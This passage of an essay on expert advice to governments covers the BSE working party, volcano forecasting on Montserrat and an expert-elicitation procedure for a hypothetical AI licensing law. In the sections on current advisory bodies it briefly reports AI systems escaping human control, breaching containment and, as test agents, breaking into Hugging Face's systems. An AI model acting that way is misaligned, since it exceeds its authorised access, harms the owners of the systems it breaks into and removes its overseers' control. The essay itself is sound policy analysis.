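The chairman, Sir Richard Southwood, was a professor of zoology at Oxford. The other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a retired director of a veterinary research institute. All four were eminent, but none specialised in the group of diseases that includes BSE, scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in humans. They consulted specialists, but there was little direct evidence about BSE because it had been known for no more than two years.

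The Southwood working party reported in February 1989. It reasoned largely from scrapie, which had been common in British sheep for over two centuries without any sign that it harmed people. If BSE was scrapie in a new host, it would probably be harmless to people too. The working party considered it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health", but added that "if our assessments of these likelihoods are incorrect, the implications would be extremely serious".

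It also forecast that 17,000 to 20,000 cattle would develop the disease, a figure people could check within a few years. The final British total was more than 180,000. One reason for the difference was that cattle feed still carried the infection after the government banned the suspect ingredients in July 1988, because mills contaminated one batch with another. Tens of thousands of the sick cattle were born after the ban.

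The government acted on some of the working party's advice and had cattle with symptoms destroyed. In November 1989 it went further than the advice and banned the organs most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. The ban probably saved many lives, because cattle could be infectious before they looked ill.

Ministers and officials emphasised the reassurance in public. In May 1990 scientists reported that a pet cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might spread to other species through food. Within days, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. This would have been a good time to ask the working party's members whether the cat's death had changed their estimate.

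On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of CJD. The most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. In Britain, 178 people are known to have died of this form of the disease.

A public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote. But they were so anxious to prevent panic that they mounted a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry judged a mistake. For years, people had cited the working party's provisional opinion as if it were a scientific certainty. Belief in that opinion also weakened the precautions, because slaughterhouses and inspectors saw less reason to apply the rules strictly.

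The working party might have prevented some of this by stating its uncertainty more usefully. "Most unlikely" could mean one chance in 20 or one in 10,000, which would justify different policies when millions of people eat beef. The members could also have listed observations that would make them reconsider, such as an infected cat or more than 20,000 infected cattle. British officials would then have had two clear warnings well before 1996.

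After variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, appeared, advisers still could not tell how many people it would kill. In 2000, epidemiologists estimated in *Nature* that it could eventually kill from 63 to 136,000 people in Britain. The top of that range was more than 700 times the number of known deaths. Because the disease can take decades to appear, the researchers had almost no evidence to rule out the higher figures, and their wide range accurately reflected that uncertainty.

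### Scoring volcanologists on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano, on the British Caribbean island of Montserrat, began to erupt in July 1995. Europeans had lived on the island since 1632 without recording an eruption. Scientists had warned in the late 1980s that the capital, Plymouth, lay in the volcano's path, but the government rebuilt public buildings there after a hurricane in 1989.

Volcanology was an established field, and the scientists who came to help from the Caribbean, Britain and the United States included some with long careers. But their experience came from other volcanoes, and they disagreed about what this one would do. The island's governor needed to know quickly whom to evacuate and when people could go home.

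Willy Aspinall, a specialist in earthquakes and risk, had the scientists use the classical model, with seed questions about volcanoes. The group then estimated the probability of events such as a larger explosion within a set period. Officials used these probabilities, along with the scientists' other advice, to help set alert levels and decide which areas to close.

The eruption suited expert elicitation unusually well. The questions concerned events only days, weeks or months ahead, so the scientists soon learned whether they had been right, and they repeated the exercise as the eruption changed. Analysts later used the method widely for similar hazards. In the database that Cooke and Goossens described in 2008, 29,079 of the 67,001 individual judgments came from volcano and dam studies.

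Geoff Wadge and Aspinall later compared the scientists' forecasts from 1997 onwards with what happened. They found that most of the forecasts that mattered for people's safety had been better than a simple baseline. Aspinall had run the process, so he was not a neutral judge, though the outcomes were public. Their review can't show how much the scoring contributed, because nobody gave the government a parallel set of forecasts that weighted the scientists equally.

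Good advice did not protect everyone. On 25 June 1997, avalanches of hot gas and rock killed 19 people in areas that the government had closed. Some of them had gone back to tend crops or look after their homes, partly because conditions in the shelters were poor and there was little farmland elsewhere. An official who restricts something people depend on has to plan for those who will ignore the restriction, and the scientists' probabilities could not replace that planning.

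### How AI safety compares

AI safety shares some features with each of these episodes but closely matches none of them. The table compares how soon evidence could test the advice, who stood to gain or lose money, how much time there was, and whether the advisers built the technology or depended on it.

| Subject | Feedback | Commercial stakes | Time available | Did the advisers build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
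| Reactor safety | Years for parts, decades for meltdowns | Large | Three years | Some worked in the nuclear field |
| Carbon dioxide | Decades | Very large | A five-day meeting, with decades to act | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Months to a few years | Small at first, then growing | Two years from letter to guidelines | Yes |
| BSE | Years, because the disease develops slowly | Large | Eight months | No |
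| Montserrat | Days to months | Small | Hours to months | No |
| AI safety | Days for tests, unknown for a catastrophe | Very large | Often only months between models | Some do |

In these cases, being able to test ideas mattered more than seniority. The volcanologists and the molecular biologists could soon check some of their beliefs and correct them. Southwood's group and Charney's group both consisted largely of eminent scientists from neighbouring fields, and neither could test its main conclusion. Charney's group could rely on well-understood physics and its estimate lasted, while Southwood's group relied on an analogy with another disease and its estimate failed. AI safety researchers can test today's models as quickly as biologists could test bacteria, but their forecasts of catastrophe often depend on analogies, as the Southwood estimate did.

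When an adviser argues from an analogy, an official can ask where it might fail. Scrapie's apparent harmlessness to people was good evidence about BSE only if the two diseases behaved alike. The arguments that "earlier technologies turned out to be manageable" and that "a more intelligent species usually dominates a less intelligent one" likewise depend on whether AI resembles the examples. An adviser who relies on either argument should be able to name an observation that would count against it.

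The most worrying difference between AI and recombinant DNA research is the money at stake. In 1974 biologists could pause their work without losing much money, and the NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. AI companies compete for enormous sums, and government agencies don't fund most of their work. A voluntary pause would be much harder to keep because each company would have reason to fear that its rivals were still working.

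Some government bodies also had conflicting duties. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, and Britain created a separate Food Standards Agency in 2000. A ministry that has to attract AI investment could face a similar conflict when it summarises a panel's findings, even if every panel member is independent.

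Some of the older methods are hard to copy in AI because the field changes so quickly. Rasmussen's team had three years, and its results were still useful 15 years later because reactors had changed slowly. A three-year study of AI would describe models that nobody uses any more. The Montserrat approach, in which a standing group repeats short rounds of questions as events unfold, fits AI better.

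People who build a technology know things that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to play down its dangers. At Asilomar, the builders seem to have overestimated the danger instead. Researchers at AI companies have also publicly warned about their own products, and some critics suspect them of exaggerating to make the products sound powerful. Test results that outsiders can repeat are a better guide for officials than the researchers' motives, because the same employer could give a person reasons to exaggerate or to reassure.

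### Why famous cases mislead

These episodes show how advice can go wrong, but not how often it does. People remember them because something dramatic followed or because the advisers turned out to be strikingly right. Suppose expert groups gave governments 200 reassurances about new hazards and 190 were correct. The ten failures would lead to deaths, inquiries and books, while the other 190 would leave nothing to write about. Someone who knew only the famous cases would conclude that expert reassurances are usually wrong.

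The lessons also depend on which cases are chosen. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, American experts warned of a possible epidemic and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after reports that the vaccine might cause a rare form of paralysis. A minister is more likely to act on the next warning when thinking of BSE than when thinking of swine flu.

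Hindsight also distorts how old advice is judged. The Southwood working party's caveat stands out now because people died. If BSE had proved harmless to people, the same report, with the same reasoning, would look like a success and its caveat like routine caution. Officials should therefore judge old advice partly by whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time. By that standard, it was defensible in 1989 to expect BSE to behave like scrapie, but it was not defensible to repeat that expectation without the caveat.

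Researchers could build a fairer sample by choosing the cases before looking at the results. They could list every committee that one government appointed to study a new hazard between, say, 1970 and 2000, record what each one predicted and how confident it was, and check what happened. Many of those committees would be obscure, and some of their predictions would be too vague to score. The share that could not be scored would also be useful to anyone about to appoint a panel on AI.

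## From expert judgment to a government decision

A probability of disaster matters to a government only alongside what a precaution would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose the licensing law would cost the country $1 billion in fees, delays and lost business. Suppose also that it would prevent a disaster that would otherwise cost $200 billion in deaths, repairs and lost output. If the cost is C, the loss is L and the chance of disaster is p, the law is worth passing when p × L is greater than C, or

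p > C/L = 1/200 = 0.5%

Pooling the answers from the panel of five AI safety researchers gives 3.5% with the geometric mean of odds and 13.2% with the mean. Both figures are far above the 0.5% threshold, so the official can pass the law without deciding which pooling rule is better. If the law cost $16 billion, the threshold would be 8%, which is between the two figures, and the official would have to choose a rule.

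| Cost of the law | Threshold | Net benefit if the risk is 3.5% | Net benefit if the risk is 13.2% | Researchers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5% | $6.0 billion | $25.4 billion | 4 of 5 |
| $16 billion | 8% | −$9.0 billion | $10.4 billion | 2 of 5 |

Morgan (2014) similarly says in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* that when experts have different ideas of how the world works, it is often best to run the analysis separately with each expert's answers and see how much the result changes.

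### Partial protection and permanent harm

Few laws are certain to prevent a disaster. If licensing would prevent only a share e of the expected loss, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). A $1 billion law that prevents a quarter of the loss is justified only if the risk is above 2%, and one that prevents a twentieth only if the risk is above 10%. The estimate of e therefore matters as much as the estimate of p, and AI safety researchers may not be the best people to give it, since someone who has run a licensing agency knows more about how companies avoid inspections.

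Permanent harm makes the loss, L, larger because the country can't rebuild what it has lost. For human extinction, any figure for L is enormous and open to dispute. If L is $100 trillion, the risk threshold for a $1 billion law is 0.001%, and nobody can tell from forecasting records whether the true risk is above or below that. The formula is much more useful for disasters that a country would survive.

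Whether the government can undo its decision also matters. Parliament can repeal a licensing law after a year, when only part of the $16 billion has been paid, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the UK's rules.

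### When waiting for evidence pays

Suppose the law costs $16 billion, and the official thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 3% or 13%. The average is 8%, exactly the threshold, so passing the law now would on average break even. Suppose also that security tests over the next year will show which figure is right, and that a tenth of the danger falls within that year.

If the tests point to 13%, a law passed then would still prevent nine tenths of a $26 billion expected loss, or $23.4 billion, which is $7.4 billion more than the law costs. If the tests point to 3%, the official drops the bill. The two results are equally likely, so waiting is worth $3.7 billion on average.

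Waiting is a mistake with the $1 billion law, because the official would pass it whatever the test results. A year's delay would only leave the country exposed to a tenth of the danger, at an average cost of $1.6 billion.

If governments wait, a law may also come too late to prevent some of the harm. If half the danger came from models that companies will release in the next year and can't recall, a later law would prevent at most $13 billion of the $26 billion loss and would no longer be worth $16 billion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of scientists advising the United Nations, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments may not have the evidence they need until it is too late to act on it.

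Before agreeing to wait for more evidence, an official should ask which result would change the decision and when it will arrive. If nobody can name such a result, waiting has little benefit. Some cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report accidents, also produce the missing evidence.

### Forecasting skill and values

Much of L depends on how highly a government chooses to value preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of more than $13 million, and its British counterpart uses between £2 million and £3 million. If a disaster killed a thousand people and did no other damage, the threshold for a $1 billion law would be about 8% using the American figure and around 30% using the British one. Even a researcher with a perfect forecasting record has no special knowledge of which government is right.

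The government also has to decide who should bear the cost. A licensing law might cost small companies more than large ones, and might protect people in other countries who pay nothing for it. The Commons committee says that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It also found that the UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk it will accept, so experts who advise on AI there have no agreed threshold to compare their estimates with.

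Some philosophers doubt that scientists can leave values out of their conclusions. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how much evidence people should require depends on what happens if they are wrong. A manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. A scientist who announces that a drug is safe has therefore already judged how bad a mistake would be.

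Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid judging whether the evidence is good enough by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. That is a good reason to ask an AI safety researcher for a probability rather than whether AI is "safe". Rudner had anticipated the reply and objected that settling on a probability is itself a judgment that the evidence is good enough. He has a point, since a researcher who thinks false reassurance is worse than a false alarm may round a 3% risk up to 5%. But an official can compare different researchers' probabilities more easily than their claims that AI is "safe".

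### Asking for forecasts under each policy

A recommendation mixes a forecast with the adviser's values, so an official does better to ask for the chance of disaster under each policy the government is considering. The table shows one researcher's hypothetical answers, assuming the same $200 billion loss.

| Policy | Cost | Chance of disaster before 2035 | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
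| No new law | None | 5% | None | None |
| Licences for AI developers | $1 billion | 4% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Better hospital security | $2 billion | 3% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Both | $3 billion | 2.4% | $5.2 billion | $2.2 billion |

This researcher might simply have said "license them" if asked for a recommendation. The forecasts show that hospital security would do more than licensing, and that adding licences to it would prevent only another $1.2 billion of losses at a cost of $1 billion. An official who dislikes giving the state control over what companies may build could reasonably decide that a net gain of $200 million is too small to justify that control.

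An official's question about a policy has to make clear that only the policy changes. If the official asks for the risk "if Parliament passes a licensing law", a researcher may think that Parliament would do so only after a frightening accident, and give a higher number than they would with no law. The official could instead write, "Suppose Parliament passes this bill in March, and nothing else about AI has changed."

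Experts' forecasts of what each policy would do are hard to check, because the government will adopt only one of the policies. A researcher who wants licences can also exaggerate their effect. An official can ask for forecasts of earlier results, such as how many companies would fail their first inspection, and check them if the policy becomes law.

United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels produce work that applies directly to decisions but avoid prescribing policy. Panels can do both by forecasting the effects of each policy option.

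### How governments take advice on AI now

The European Commission chooses the scientific panel that helps it enforce the EU's AI Act. The Act requires members to have up-to-date expertise, be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. The Commission appointed the experts in a personal capacity in June 2026, and they first met in person on 23 November, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The experts can warn the Commission about risks that might affect the whole EU.

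Much of the panel's known work has been to help regulators ask better questions. After a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped human control, panel members contributed to requests for information that the Commission's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. Experts can help write such questions using their knowledge of how AI systems work, without relying on anyone's forecast of catastrophe.

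The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers a wider subject and has no role in enforcement. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They came from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN assessed their expertise and also considered gender, region and discipline, with at most two members of any nationality. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Choosing people for "outstanding expertise" tends to favour eminence, which is a poor guide to forecasting skill. But the panel mainly reviews existing research, and deep knowledge of a subject should help more with that.

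Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had full control of the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. Since Bengio helps to lead both projects, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

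The British committee works differently, because its 11 members are politicians. They question witnesses, publish the written evidence and make recommendations. In their report of 18 November, they call for action on all ten gaps, including powers to test models, mandatory reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Voters can hold them responsible for their value judgments, but the members have to rely on experts for the science.

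None of these bodies appears to score its experts on questions with known answers.

Consensus reports also give readers limited information about disagreement. The UN panel's July report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel smoothed over disagreements, although its job includes documenting them. A minister who reads "broad consensus" can't tell whether two or fifteen members dissented.

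In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, organise a consensus process for AI policy similar to the IPCC's. IPCC scientists try to reach agreement through discussion rather than votes. When they can't, their reports may describe the rival interpretations and attach dissenters' comments. Bommasani wrote before the UN panel existed. He saw the International AI Safety Report as a summary of evidence and thought there was no established process anywhere for forming a consensus. He also acknowledged that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry money.

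### The dispute over the UN panel's funders

Members of the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But in July, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that its report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews confidential declarations.

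Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They and their publisher disclosed connections of their own. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, had received money from the Omidyar Network.

Other people had worried about panel members' ties to employers and governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology companies. It also noted that the resolution creating the panel did not specify how its working rules would be set. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

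On September 21, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel criticized current training methods and safeguards. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

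Some connections between AI safety research and the companies' backers were already public. At its launch, LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, named the investor Jaan Tallinn and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy among its early donors. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large grant in 2017. Donations to a safety non-profit are not evidence that anyone changed a finding.

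It is hard to tell which way such a tie would bias an expert's advice. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may prefer reassuring advice, while one who fears human extinction may prefer warnings. Criticism of OpenAI could also help its competitors. An official therefore can't correct for the tie by raising or lowering an estimate.

Excluding everyone with a connection would rule out many of the experts in a small field with one dominant funder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a compromise in which the main committee has no direct ties to industry or government, but each working group may include up to three experts with links to industry. An official can also calculate the result with and without the experts who have a conflict of interest. If the researcher who said 50% had one, leaving out that answer would lower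 the panel's mean from 13.2% to 4.0%. That would change the decision on the $16 billion law but not on the $1 billion one.

Officials can check findings directly against the evidence. For example, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records can show what the agents did, regardless of who funds the scientists who read them.

### A procedure for the licensing decision

Morgan advises using formal elicitation only when the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. If a laboratory study could answer the question in two months, the official should fund that instead.

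In its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), the European Food Safety Authority divides the work of eliciting expert judgments among three groups. One defines the problem, another plans the study and selects the experts, and a third questions them. This makes it harder for officials who want a particular answer to influence how the experts reach their judgments. The guidance describes three methods: Cooke's method, which scores experts on seed questions with known answers; the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously; and the Sheffield method, in which a facilitator helps a group agree on one probability distribution.

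The table adapts these ideas to the licensing bill. It assumes one analyst and twelve experts, each paid $1,000 a day for three days. The costs are rough planning figures.

| Step | Weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frame the question | 1–2 | $15,000 |
| 2. Recruit experts from rival camps and write seed questions | 3–7 | $30,000 |
| 3. Elicit answers privately | 8–9 | $17,000 |
| 4. Score the answers to seed questions | 10 | $3,000 |
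| 5. Discuss the evidence, then 6. elicit again | 11 | $30,000 |
| 7. Publish the results and dissents | 12–15 | $10,000 |
| 8. Rescore | Every year | $20,000 a year |

The first round costs about $105,000, or roughly a hundredth of 1% of the cost of the cheaper law.

When framing the question, the official defines what counts as a disaster, lists the policies, and works out the threshold for each. An outside auditor should keep the thresholds secret until the end. Otherwise, an expert who knows the government will act above 2% has a reason to say 3%.

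The panel should cover the range of respected views. It doesn't have to be a random sample because, as Morgan stresses, elicitation is not an opinion poll. The official might invite four AI safety researchers, four machine-learning researchers who doubt that the risk is large, two computer security specialists and two people who have run licensing schemes. All would declare their interests publicly before answering.

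About 15 seed questions are enough for the first round. Most should be retrodictions, which the analyst can score immediately. Predictions for the next few months can go into the yearly rescoring.

In the private interviews, each expert answers the seed questions, estimates the risk under each policy and gives reasons. The analyst should not reveal anyone's score until the second round of answers is complete. If the experts knew who had scored highest, they might defer to that person, and the panel would lose some of its independent judgments.

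The discussion takes a day and follows the IDEA protocol, with names removed from the estimates. The experts answer again in private the next day.

The published report should give the equal-weighted and performance-weighted results, every expert's answers under a label, and a page from anyone who disagrees with the summary. The plan has to state in advance which result the official will use. The official could use the performance-weighted result for near-term quantities, if the scores pass the plan's tests, and the equal-weighted result for the chance of disaster by 2035.

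Each year, the analyst scores the predictions that have come due and asks everyone to update their estimates. Replacing a few members at each update would bring in new people without losing the record. A standing panel can also work faster in an emergency. If ministers need an answer within two weeks, the analyst can start with the private interviews because the experts are already in place and have scores.

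### Objections from experts and ministers

Experts who refuse to take a test can still submit evidence and criticise the questions, but the official has no reason to give their probabilities extra weight for their reputation. Refusals are a bigger problem if they come mostly from one side. If six of eight sceptics decline and only one of eight worried researchers does, the official should publish those numbers and recruit more sceptics before continuing.

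Low scores could embarrass experts, particularly in a field where everyone knows everyone else. Labels such as "expert 3" give limited protection in a group of twelve, because colleagues may recognise an unusual argument. The analyst can publish the scores and the reasons in separate lists with different labels, and have an independent reviewer check that they match. It also helps to tell experts beforehand that about three quarters of participants in earlier studies failed the usual calibration test. A poor score is normal and is weak evidence about the quality of someone's research.

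Experts can also try to influence the result. Cooke's scoring discourages false answers to seed questions, but no score can penalise an exaggerated probability of disaster in time to affect the decision. If the researcher who said 50% had said 90% instead, the panel's mean would have risen from 13.2% to 21.2%, while the median would have stayed at 5%. An official who suspects exaggeration should look at the median as well as the mean, and should ask for the reasons behind any extreme answer, since it may be right.

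Ministers often want experts to agree publicly, because opponents can quote any disagreement. Experts using the Sheffield method can agree on a single probability distribution, but a group under pressure to agree may leave out a view that turns out to be correct. Hiding doubt can also damage ministers politically, as British ministers found after they had reassured the public about mad cow disease.

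A summary can give a minister one clear conclusion and still show that the experts disagree. For the cheaper law, it could read, "Estimates of the risk range from 0.1% to 50%. The law is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.5%, and four of the five experts put it higher than that." For the $16 billion law, it would have to read, "Only two of the five estimates are high enough to justify the cost." If the minister goes ahead anyway, Parliament can ask whether the minister trusts those two experts more or thinks the disaster would do more than $200 billion in damage.
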